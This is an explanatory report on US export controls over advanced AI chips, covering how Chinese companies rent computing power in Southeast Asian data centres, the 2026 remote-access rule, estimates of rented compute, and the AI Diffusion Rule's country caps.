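# Cloud data centres in third countries and the control of advanced AI chips

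## How computing power is rented across borders, and why export law did not cover it

Advanced AI chips are processors built for the arithmetic behind modern artificial intelligence. The United States has restricted their sale to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company can use them without owning any. Companies in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and elsewhere fill data centres with these chips and rent out the computing power over the internet. Using chips over a network is called *remote access*. The *host state* is the country where the data centre is located, if that is neither the United States nor the customer's home country.

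The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the US rules on exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. For years after 2022, the EAR required a licence to ship an advanced chip to China but generally none to let a Chinese company log in to the same kind of chip in another country. BIS changed this with its remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026. Earlier statements that such renting is legal describe the law before that date.

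### What the chips do, and how US rules measure them

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, arranged in tables. To process text, a computer multiplies the parameters by numbers that represent the text and adds up the results. An ordinary processor performs a small number of these steps at once, while an AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs thousands. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, a program measures the error and adjusts every parameter slightly, and the cycle repeats over trillions of fragments.

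Meta estimated that training the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 can do at most about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so one chip would need more than 1,200 years. Meta used about 16,000 H100s, which at full speed would finish in about four weeks. Real runs take longer because chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. The chips also have to exchange results constantly over a very fast network, so they are normally housed in one building or a few closely linked ones. A company that wants to train at this scale must buy or rent such a cluster.

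The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) most recently gave its reasons for restricting the chips in its remote-access rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It argued that advanced models could help a rival develop weapons of mass destruction and better conventional weapons, and carry out cyber-espionage and disinformation campaigns. (US documents from late 2026 use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where older ones use "AI", because a presidential order replaced the term.) Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a wider aim of limiting the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier models, for both military and civilian purposes.

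To decide which chips count as advanced, the EAR uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP). It came in with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the controls of October 2022. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (length in bits of the numbers used)

A multiply-accumulate is one multiplication followed by one addition. Manufacturers count it as two operations, which is why the TPP formula includes a factor of 2. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. At 8 bits the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its TPP is the same, and a maker cannot change a chip's rating by quoting its speed at another precision. Nvidia also advertises 1,979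 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, but that figure assumes the chip can skip multiplications by zero, a shortcut that the EAR excludes from the calculation.

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the most tightly controlled category, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. The *aggregate TPP* of a group of chips is the sum of their TPPs, so a thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. BIS uses aggregate TPP in the remote-access rule to separate large rentals from small ones.

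The restrictions on China have loosened as well as tightened. Under a January 2026 policy from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, officials consider licences for chips below 21,000 TPP case by case. This covers Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but more memory. The newer B200, at roughly 36,000, is over the limit. Among other conditions, the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and a US laboratory must test the chips, according to the BIS *News and Updates* (2026) page. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, notes that applicants must also disclose who will use the chips remotely. BIS was already concerned with remote users, at least for chips going to China, ten months before it wrote a general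 rule about them.

### Who stands behind a rented chip

Half a dozen companies can stand between the factory that makes a chip and the person who uses it. A chip maker such as Nvidia designs the processor and has a contract manufacturer produce it. A server builder such as Dell or Supermicro mounts the chips, typically eight at a time, in a machine with memory and network connections. The cloud provider, in the usual sense, is the company that buys and owns these servers. It may put them in its own building or use *co-location*, in which an operator leases floor space, power and cooling for other companies' machines. It can rent to the final customer directly or sell capacity in bulk to a reseller. The final customer, or tenant, logs in from elsewhere, often from another country. A large US cloud company may fill several of these roles, while a regional provider is more likely to fill only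 one.

Each company knows its own contract partners well and the rest of the chain poorly.

| Role | What it ordinarily knows | What it ordinarily does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Which server builders and large buyers take its chips | Who rents the finished servers |
| Server builder | The buyer and the delivery address | Where the servers go if the buyer moves them, and who logs in |
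| Server owner | Its direct customer, the payments, the hours and number of chips used | What the customer is computing, and who stands behind a reseller |
| Building operator | Which company leases the space, how much power it draws, who enters | Who uses the servers over the network |
| Reseller | The account details of its own customers | Whether a customer is acting for somebody else |
| Tenant | The price, the type of chip, usually the region | Through whose hands the chips came |

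The owner of the servers is best placed to know more. Providers already meter use to bill for it, as Tang and Tran note, and can reduce or cut off access at once. Tan (2026) adds in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that providers have the technical means to monitor what customers run. Most say that they do not, partly to protect customers' privacy. The owner's lack of knowledge is therefore partly a matter of policy, and a regulator could ask it to find out more.

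A tenant can still hide by renting through a shell company that conceals its real owners, or by connecting through a private network that disguises its location. It can also divide a large job among several providers, so that each sees only a modest-sized customer.

### Controls on the sale of the chip

When computing power is rented across borders, a seller first supplies the chips to a company in the host state, and that company then sells the use of them to a tenant. Export law treated these two transactions very differently.

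The EAR can impose three kinds of condition on the sale of the chips. One is a *destination control*, which depends on the country the goods are going to. Under the remote-access rule, for instance, an exporter needs a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of the chain of ownership) is headquartered in the United States.

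A *user control* depends on who receives the goods, wherever that person or company is. The most relevant example, described in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), has applied since 17 November 2023. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in Country Group D:5. That group is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. An exporter therefore needs a licence to sell H100s to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company, even for use in Singapore.

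An *end-use control* depends on what the goods or services are for. It usually applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" of that purpose, which under the EAR includes being aware that it is highly probable. Long-standing end-use controls cover work on missiles and on chemical and biological weapons. The remote-access rule adds one for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or a D:5 country.

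Suppose a Malaysian-owned company bought H100 servers in early 2026 for a data centre in Johor and rented them to a Shanghai firm for ordinary commercial AI training. The sale needed no licence. BIS was not then enforcing a licence requirement for Malaysia as a destination, and commercial training was not a forbidden end use. The user control did not apply because the buyer was Malaysian and the Shanghai firm received no chips. The remaining question was whether the rental needed a licence.

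### Why the rental was not an export

In October 2008, an enquirer asked the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applied to grid and cloud computing, then fairly new services that let customers store data or run programs on distant machines. The enquirer explained that the provider could not see which application a customer was running. In an advisory opinion of 13 January 2009, BIS replied that providing computing capacity was a service outside the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2009).

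As a result, a provider is not the exporter when a user sends the results of a computation abroad, and it does not have to ask about a customer's nationality. BIS set two limits. A provider that sends the user controlled software, or unpublished technical instructions for using the system, is exporting those items in the normal way. A US provider also needs a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist certain missile, chemical or biological weapons work, because that control applies to services as well as goods.

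In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its earlier reasoning to programs that customers use on a remote server without downloading them. BIS reasoned that no software is exported, because the user sends data to the server and gets processed data back.

These letters answered particular enquirers about particular facts. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) stresses that BIS never intended them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. It traces the difficulty to the definition of "export" in the EAR, which dates from a time of physical shipments and machines on the customer's own premises. Yet the principle in the letters did not depend on how much computing power was involved, and after October 2022 it applied to clusters that no one in 2009 had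 in mind. In May 2026 Tan called Chinese companies' rentals of computing power "perfectly legal", even inside the United States. Lawyers might have disputed the word "perfectly", since BIS made assertions in the remote-access rule about the legal status of earlier deployments that Morrison Foerster considers contestable.

Accounts also differ on how far BIS could have acted sooner. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of a bill to bring remote access under export law, said that BIS had no authority to require a licence for it. Tan argues that BIS has few tools for chips inside the United States, because selling a chip to a company that operates there is not an export. For chips abroad, Tan says, BIS could always have attached conditions to the export of the hardware and chose not to. The 2009 opinion supports this second point. In it, BIS wrote that export terms restricting who could access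 a computer still applied when the owner used it to provide a service outside the EAR. BIS made an exception for cloud systems in which nobody could tell which machine a given user was on.

In November 2026, BIS chose to regulate remote access through the hardware. The new licence requirement applies to the chips and to what the data centre does with them. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the old carve-out for computing services is now much narrower but still exists.

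### Compute governance and its weak point

Export controls on chips are the most developed application of *compute governance*, which means steering the development of AI by controlling the hardware that supplies its computing power, or "compute". Hardware is easier to control than trained models, which anyone who holds them can copy, or research ideas, which spread through papers and through people who change jobs. An advanced chip is a physical object that very few companies can make, and a large training run needs thousands of them. A government that decides who gets the chips can therefore influence who trains the most capable models, and can estimate how much computing each country or company can do.

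All of this assumes that whoever has the chips also uses them, but renting separates the two. The number of chips in China is therefore a poor guide to what Chinese companies can train. Mike Lawler, the Republican who sponsored the House version of the bill, called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report, many lawmakers and policymakers see cloud computing as a loophole. It is hardest to close in third countries, because the chips can arrive there lawfully and US officials have less power to inspect a data centre or gather intelligence there than at home. Tan suspects that this is why Chinese companies prefer to rent in Southeast Asia rather than in the United States.

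In one respect, though, a rented chip is easier to control than a sold one. A provider can end a rental the same day, whereas a chip that has reached China cannot be recalled. Ending a rental only prevents further training, however, and a tenant that has already downloaded a finished model keeps it. Tan also mentions the argument that renting lets US intelligence agencies see what Chinese developers are doing. That argument is stronger for American cloud companies than for a Malaysian-owned provider in Johor, because US law allows the government to collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad.

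## What Chinese companies rent abroad, and how much it matters

A Chinese company that cannot lawfully import advanced chips has had three ways to use them. It can rent chips that someone else owns in another country, buy chips abroad through a subsidiary, or have chips smuggled into China. US law has treated these very differently, though news reports often don't distinguish between them.

### Three routes to the same chips

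Renting was generally lawful until the remote-access rule took effect on 19 November 2026, because the tenant received no goods. The provider still had to have obtained its chips lawfully, to screen its customers against US sanctions lists and to avoid forbidden end uses such as weapons work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, summarises the law the same way in *Diversion and resale* (April 2026).

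Chinese companies' purchases of advanced chips through foreign subsidiaries have needed a US licence since November 2023, as BIS restated in guidance in May 2026. In 2025, after Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, industry sources told Nikkei Asia that Chinese companies were still looking into buying Nvidia chips abroad. The report, as carried by KrASIA, mentions new subsidiaries or affiliates and partnerships with telecom operators. The sources believed that US controls did not apply to chips bought abroad, but the controls did apply to advanced chips if the buyer had a Chinese parent. A foreign telecom operator, however, could buy the chips in its own name and lawfully rent them to Chinese companies.

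Diversion, the physical movement of chips to China without a licence, was illegal throughout, but only under US law. Epoch AI notes that selling the chips inside China is legal there, so brokers advertise them fairly openly. A rental company can also serve as cover for diversion, as Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, is suspected of doing.

### The rentals on record

Almost everything known about individual rentals comes from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*, which relied on unnamed sources. Most other accounts repeat their reporting.

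In November 2025 the *Journal* reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Blackwell, which includes the B200, is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100 and H200. According to PC Gamer's account of the story, Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a server builder in Silicon Valley. Aivres then sold 32 racks of 72 chips each to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. Indosat bought the servers only after securing INF Tech as a customer. Inspur, a Chinese company that the US government blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent. Lawyers considered the arrangement completely legal because INF Tech received only computing time, according to Tom's Hardware. Some observers worried that blacklisted companies might copy it.

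ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, planned a cluster about sixteen times as large. In March 2026 the *Journal* reported that it was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian provider, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, containing roughly 36,000 B200 chips. The Manila Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (2026) describes this as a plan that might still fall through, so the 36,000 chips should not be counted as already in use. Aolani would own and operate the cluster and buy the servers from Aivres, which also built the servers in the INF Tech deal. The hardware would cost about $2.5 billion, while Aolani had about $100 million worth at the time. Tom's Hardware reported that it was unclear who was paying for the expansion. If ByteDance was paying, Aolani's ownership would be little more than a formality, but the licence requirement depended on who received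 the chips. Nvidia raised no objection. ByteDance was also considering a cluster of more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that Tencent, which owns the messaging service WeChat, was using B200 chips near Osaka. The chips belong to Datasection, a Japanese company that had moved from marketing services into AI infrastructure only the year before, according to Benzinga (2025). The *Financial Times* passage quoted by Wccftech says the contracts are worth more than $1.2 billion and cover "a significant portion" of Datasection's 15,000 chips. Tan and some other writers describe this less precisely as a $1.2 billion deal for 15,000 chips. Tencent dealt with Datasection through a third party, so checking the name in the contract might not have revealed Tencent's involvement.

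*Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025), a *Journal* report of 13 June 2025, described the oldest of the four cases. That March, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase. The drives held 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips. The engineers' employer, which the opening of the report does not name, had rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips. At the usual eight chips to a server, that would be about 2,400 chips, close to the size of the INF Tech cluster. The engineers loaded the data, planning to build a model in Malaysia and take it home. Malaysia's government said it was checking the reports, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025).

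Chinese companies typically lease a data centre that a non-Chinese company owns and operates, according to people familiar with the practice cited in The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a reprint from the *Financial Times*. Tan puts the usual length of these leases at five to seven years. Unlike the hourly rentals that the word "cloud" suggests, such a lease covers much of a chip's useful life, so the tenant pays for most of the machine without owning it. Gardizy, in *China’s Nvidia Loophole*, reported that ByteDance had also rented Nvidia's best chips from the American company Oracle inside the United States, and that China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, had sought a similar arrangement. Tan counts at least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state that have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third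 countries, though they may not have obtained it.

### Models that Chinese companies have trained abroad

The best evidence concerns Alibaba and ByteDance. Two people with direct knowledge told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that both were training their latest language models in data centres across Southeast Asia. The newspaper ranked Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao models among the best in the world. Offshore training had increased steadily since April 2025, when the Trump administration moved to restrict the H20.

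DeepSeek was the exception. People familiar with the company said it trained its models in China, on a large stock of Nvidia chips it had built up before the export bans, and that Huawei engineers were working at its headquarters. So a Chinese company could become one of the leading AI developers without renting chips abroad, at least if it had bought its own early enough.

The case of Moonshot AI is less clear. Its Kimi K3 model, released in July 2026, came close to the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models on benchmarks. Soon afterwards, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of illegally obtaining Nvidia's best hardware and of also using such chips remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand. According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), the official had not coordinated the accusation with the Commerce Department. The accusation combines illegal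 acquisition of chips with remote use, which was then lawful, and does not establish where Moonshot trained the model.

Chinese technology companies rent computing power abroad mainly to train large general models and to serve customers outside China. They are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so they must train at home when they adapt a model to a Chinese client's own records. They also increasingly use Chinese chips for *inference*, which is running a finished model to answer users' requests.

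### How many chips in all

Nobody has a reliable total for the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in the spring of 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reports that none of the four big American cloud providers would say, when asked, what share of their computing power served companies based in China. BIS did not begin listing the countries where Chinese companies use advanced AI chips remotely until August 2026, according to Stanciuc.

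Analysts give their estimates in *H100-equivalents*, the number of H100s that would perform the same number of 8-bit operations per second at peak speed. A B200 counts as about 2.5. The unit leaves out memory, networking and software, which also affect how useful a chip is.

ChinaTalk's estimate is about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. It comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gives each uncertain quantity a range of plausible values, and a computer repeatedly draws one value from each range and adds them up, which yields a distribution of totals. The inputs include clusters built for Chinese companies in Southeast Asia, among them projects by Tencent and Alibaba, and capacity in American, European and other Asian data centres, which the author inferred from tender documents and press reports. A multiplier then allows for rentals that nobody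 has discovered. The largest uncertainty among the inputs is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. (SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has described ByteDance as Oracle's largest customer.)

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated a floor and a ceiling for the amount Chinese companies rent. The ceiling starts from the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading chip designers sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that do not offer cloud services left about 16 million. Subtracting what the leading American AI labs use left 11 million, and accounting for smaller buyers reduced the figure to about 9 million. Chinese companies could reach that ceiling only if nobody else in the world rented any compute. The floor, about 670,000, is the sum of the rentals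 that journalists have reported. King thinks the true figure is probably near the floor, provided the reports are accurate.

The two central figures, 670,000 and 1.03 million, are closer than their methods would suggest, but they are not independent because both rely on the same few press reports. Much of the gap between them comes from what each author assumes about deals that have not become public. The four cases described above total about 135,000 H100-equivalents, an eighth of ChinaTalk's median, even counting all of Datasection's chips and the whole ByteDance plan. The rest of that median consists of other large clusters, especially the one in Johor, and an allowance for what is not known. ChinaTalk's author considers the least understood part to be rentals from *neoclouds*, young companies that rent out mainly AI chips, and has heard many stories of Chinese customers asking them for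 capacity.

There are two checks on ChinaTalk's wider count, though neither isolates the rented part. In ChinaTalk's companion article, Nick Corvino worked from demand, estimating how much computing power China's AI companies would need to train and run their models. Corvino reached about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for everything China can use, at home and abroad, almost exactly the total from the supply side. The two authors did not compare numbers until both had finished, though Corvino calls the demand method less precise and grants that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. Separately, a reader of the supply-side article pointed to a Chinese official's speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official was counting 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, not far from ChinaTalk's 1.8 million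 for chips inside China.

Epoch AI has estimated smuggling but not rentals. Its *Geopolitics of AI* attributes about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 to China, including chips that China makes itself. These figures follow customs records, so a chip in Johor counts as Malaysian whoever uses it. Including ChinaTalk's estimate of rentals would raise China's share by about five percentage points.

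*US Money and Nvidia Chips Built China's AI Hub in Southeast Asia* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation, which found that at least 29 of 85 large data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came from companies with partial Chinese ownership or Chinese customers. The count shows how common Chinese involvement is, but it cannot be used to estimate how many chips Chinese companies rent, because a data centre with one Chinese customer among many counts the same as one that ByteDance fills.

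### Is renting really the weak point?

Lawler's phrase "weakest link" implies that rentals give Chinese companies a large share of what the controls are meant to deny them. ChinaTalk's figures for the four sources can be compared because the same author counted them all in the same unit.

| Source of computing power | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips used remotely, outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
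| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million |

On these numbers, remote access is the largest source, at 36% of the total. The share falls to about a quarter at the bottom of ChinaTalk's range for rentals and rises to half at the top. Using King's 670,000 instead gives 27%. King's article gives the effect as an increase of over 60% in China's computing power. That figure is higher mainly because it is measured against China's computing power without rentals rather than against the total.

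The figure for smuggled chips is at least as uncertain. ChinaTalk projected forward a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. After prosecutors accused people at the server builder Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's total is higher, about 660,000 through the end of 2025. It combined an estimate that scaled up the known cases to allow for undetected ones with another that multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each might handle. Epoch AI also assumed that more of the smuggled chips were Blackwells than ChinaTalk did. Using Epoch AI's figure would lower the rented share only from 36% to 34%.

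Legal sales could grow quickly under US rules. ChinaTalk's total leaves out the H200, which President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell to approved Chinese customers in December 2025. King cites reports of a cap of 75,000 chips per customer. Ten customers buying the maximum would add 750,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as much as all the Chinese-made chips in the table. But Liu reported in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount* that Beijing intended to let some of the biggest companies buy only a small number. The US rules before November 2026 were also odd, because they restricted the chips Chinese companies could import more tightly than the chips they could use abroad. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would equal about 90,000 H100s, more than the company could reportedly buy in H200s under a licence, and would use Blackwell chips, which it could not have imported under any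 licence.

Rented chips contribute more to training than their computing power alone suggests. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese chips always perform as advertised, and notes that Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips. Many of the legally bought chips are H20s, which are good at inference but have only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power. A rented Blackwell cluster has current hardware and Nvidia's support. Epoch AI studied 1,604 job advertisements from Chinese AI companies and concluded that the companies often use domestic chips for inference but rarely to pre-train large models. Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Chinese production will not fill the gap soon, as Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

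ChinaTalk itself concludes that Chinese companies probably cannot use the rented chips for large-scale training because of latency, the delay as signals travel between China and the data centre. That argument seems wrong, because the constant traffic between the chips in a training run stays inside the building. The link to China has to carry only the data at the start, some monitoring, and the finished model at the end, and in the Malaysian case the data went by suitcase. The reader who cited the official speech made the same objection and thought China's limits on exporting user data were a bigger obstacle. The reports about Qwen and Doubao also count against the latency argument. A better reason for caution is that the million H100-equivalents are scattered over many sites and tenants, so no company could use all of them to train one model.

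### What one tenant can do with 2,300 chips

Tan gives another reason not to exaggerate the problem. Tan writes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips are enough for *fine-tuning*, which adapts an existing model to particular tasks with a modest amount of extra training, but that training a new frontier model would take orders of magnitude more.

INF Tech's cluster, equivalent to about 5,750 H100s, appears too small to train today's largest models in a useful time, but it could train older ones. It could repeat Meta's largest Llama 3.1 training run, from 2024, in about 11 weeks at full speed or about five months at half speed, which would be feasible for a start-up trying to match a two-year-old model. A training run ten times as large would take more than two years at full speed, and the model would be out of date by the time it was finished.

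At full speed, the 36,000 B200s in ByteDance's planned cluster could repeat the Llama run in five days and finish one ten times as large in seven weeks. Tan's point therefore holds for INF Tech and for the unnamed company in the Malaysian case, whose rentals drew much of the early attention. It has little bearing on the few very large tenants, which account for most of the volume in the estimates and have the staff to train frontier models. A control with a size threshold could exempt INF Tech and lose little effectiveness, provided that a large tenant could not pose as several small ones.

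### Why Southeast Asia

Distance matters little to training, so it explains less of the pattern than one might expect. It matters more to staff who have to visit a site and to customers, who notice delays when they are waiting for an answer. Alibaba and ByteDance also use the region's data centres to sell cloud services outside China. Wen (2026), in *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, writes that land, electricity and fast-growing digital markets draw both American and Chinese companies.

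Electricity matters more for its availability than for its price. A rack of the kind INF Tech uses draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so 500 of them need about 60 megawatts before cooling, and few places can supply that at short notice. Cheap power alone would not bring a tenant to Johor, because electricity costs much less than the servers. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, INF Tech's 32 racks would use about $3.4 million worth of electricity a year, while the servers, spread over five years, cost about $20 million a year.

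Renting abroad has drawbacks that a company with its own chips at home would avoid. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese developers hoping to rent Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, face small allocations, little freedom to customise the system and sometimes a wait. Chinese companies accept these drawbacks because the best chips are abroad. A data centre operator in Singapore told the *Financial Times* that coming to the region was "an obvious choice" because the chips were the best and the arrangement was legal.

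The same was true of data centres in the United States before November 2026, and American providers have far more capacity. Tan attributes the preference for Southeast Asia to fear of US intelligence collection, which is easier on American soil. This explanation fits the leases with Indosat and Aolani, but not ByteDance's cluster with Oracle. Oracle is an American company, so it is open to such collection wherever its servers are. ByteDance's earlier rentals inside the United States fit the explanation even less well. Fear of surveillance may influence where smaller or more secretive tenants rent, but the largest seem to rent wherever they can get enough chips.

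By the autumn of 2026 the tenants' main worry was losing access. Chinese AI companies were trying to reserve Nvidia capacity at data centres abroad, according to three people familiar with the matter cited in The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (12 November 2026). The companies expected tighter rules because of a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive. Smaller labs were also considering approaching Southeast Asian providers. On 16 November BIS released the remote-access rule, Haslam (2026) reported in *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. By 1 December Nvidia had told its Southeast Asian partners that it was temporarily suspending shipments, according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*. The suspension delays new clusters but removes no chips from the data centres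 that Chinese companies have already leased.

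## The AI Diffusion Rule and the dispute over limits on whole countries

The remote-access rule depends on who uses the chips in a data centre. Twenty-two months earlier, BIS had tried to control the same data centres with the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited how many advanced chips each country could import. The Biden administration published the rule in its last week in office in January 2025 and gave companies until 15 May to comply. The Trump administration dropped it two days before that date, so no exporter had to observe the caps. The dispute is still relevant because a government that wants to control computing power abroad has to decide whether to limit the chips, the users or both.

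### Three groups of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, then waived or relaxed that requirement depending on the destination. BIS made the requirement worldwide because Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries the controls did not cover, and because it wanted to know where large numbers of chips were and who owned them.

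The allied tier had 19 members: the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand and 12 countries in western Europe. BIS chose places whose governments acted to prevent diversion and whose companies would probably use AI in ways that served shared security interests. Companies based there could import advanced chips without a licence after signing a certificate about their use.

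The embargoed tier consisted of Macau and Country Group D:5. *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, a client note from the law firm Steptoe, counts 25 destinations in this tier. BIS kept the existing near-total ban on these destinations.

Every other country fell into the middle tier, including Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Israel, Switzerland and Poland. The Gulf states had already needed licences since October 2023, while Malaysia and Singapore had not. A company's home country mattered as well as its location. For example, the Frankfurt subsidiary of a Malaysian company did not qualify for the exemption that German companies had.

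BIS also put a new control on *model weights*, the trained parameters of an AI model. It covered models whose developers kept the weights private and that were trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, more than two and a half times the computing used to train the largest Llama 3.1 model. BIS reasoned that anyone who stole the weights would have the model permanently. It therefore wanted such models, and the clusters large enough to train them, to stay mainly in the United States and allied countries.

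### The caps, counted in chips

BIS set its limits in TPP. Dividing them by the H100's TPP of 15,824 gives the equivalent number of H100s. The quarterly limits for one type of approved company come to round numbers (40,000, 60,000 and 80,000), so BIS very probably chose them in H100s and then converted them to TPP.

| Route into a middle-tier country | Limit | In H100s | In B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
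| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 | 750 |
| Licensed imports, whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million TPP | 50,000 | 22,000 |
| Licensed imports after government assurances | up to 1.58 billion TPP | 100,000 | 44,000 |
| Nationally approved company, early 2025 | 633 million TPP | 40,000 | 17,600 |
| Nationally approved company, 2027 | 5.06 billion TPP | 320,000 | 141,000 |
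| Company approved worldwide | 7% of its own total per country | varies | varies |

Small orders needed no licence if the buyer dealt directly with the exporter, not through a distributor, and certified that it was still within its allowance for the year. BIS counted all purchases under the same ultimate parent together, so a company could not multiply its allowance by setting up subsidiaries.

A buyer that wanted more applied for a licence with a purchase order. BIS would normally approve these applications until the country's licensed total reached 790 million TPP, and refuse them after that. The total excluded chips that had arrived before 2025 and chips that owners had lost, scrapped or resold. A government could as much as double its country's limit by giving the US government satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips.

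Large data centre companies could also obtain chips through the validated end user programme, which lets the US government approve a buyer in advance. BIS had opened the programme to data centres in October 2024, and it now split the approval into a worldwide and a national version.

Only companies from the allied tier could get worldwide approval, which let them build anywhere outside the embargoed tier if they kept at least 75% of their computing power in allied countries and no more than 7% in any single non-allied country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. National approval was also open to companies from the middle tier, but it required a separate application for each country, and each company had a ceiling that rose every quarter until 2027. BIS set the ceilings about 12 months, or one generation of models, behind the cluster size it expected the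 most advanced training to need.

BIS counted only licensed imports towards the 790 million country cap, so the cap did not limit how many chips a country could have. An American cloud company with two million H100s in total could have placed 140,000 of them in Malaysia, nearly three times the cap, and 500,000 across the whole middle tier, spread over at least four countries.

Companies seeking approval had to accept detailed security conditions. They could not have ties to the militaries of embargoed countries or depend on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies based there. They had to report any investment from those countries of at least 1% of the company or $1 million, whichever was lower. Their data centres had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. Server rooms could not have windows, and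 each site needed either a roving guard at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. Companies had to send BIS an inventory of their chips twice a year.

National applicants also had to list their current and potential customers and explain how they would check that no chip had left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long signals took to travel to nearby secure servers, an early official mention of location verification. If one company owned the chips and another operated them, both needed approval.

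### One planned Malaysian cluster under the cap

The cluster of 36,000 B200s that ByteDance was planning with Aolani Cloud in early 2026 would have exceeded Malaysia's three-year cap. At roughly 36,000 TPP per chip, it adds up to about 1.3 billion TPP, or 1.6 times the cap. Even if nobody else in Malaysia had applied for a licence, BIS would have approved only about 22,000 of the chips. If government assurances had doubled the cap, the whole cluster would have fitted, leaving less than a fifth of the allocation for the rest of the country.

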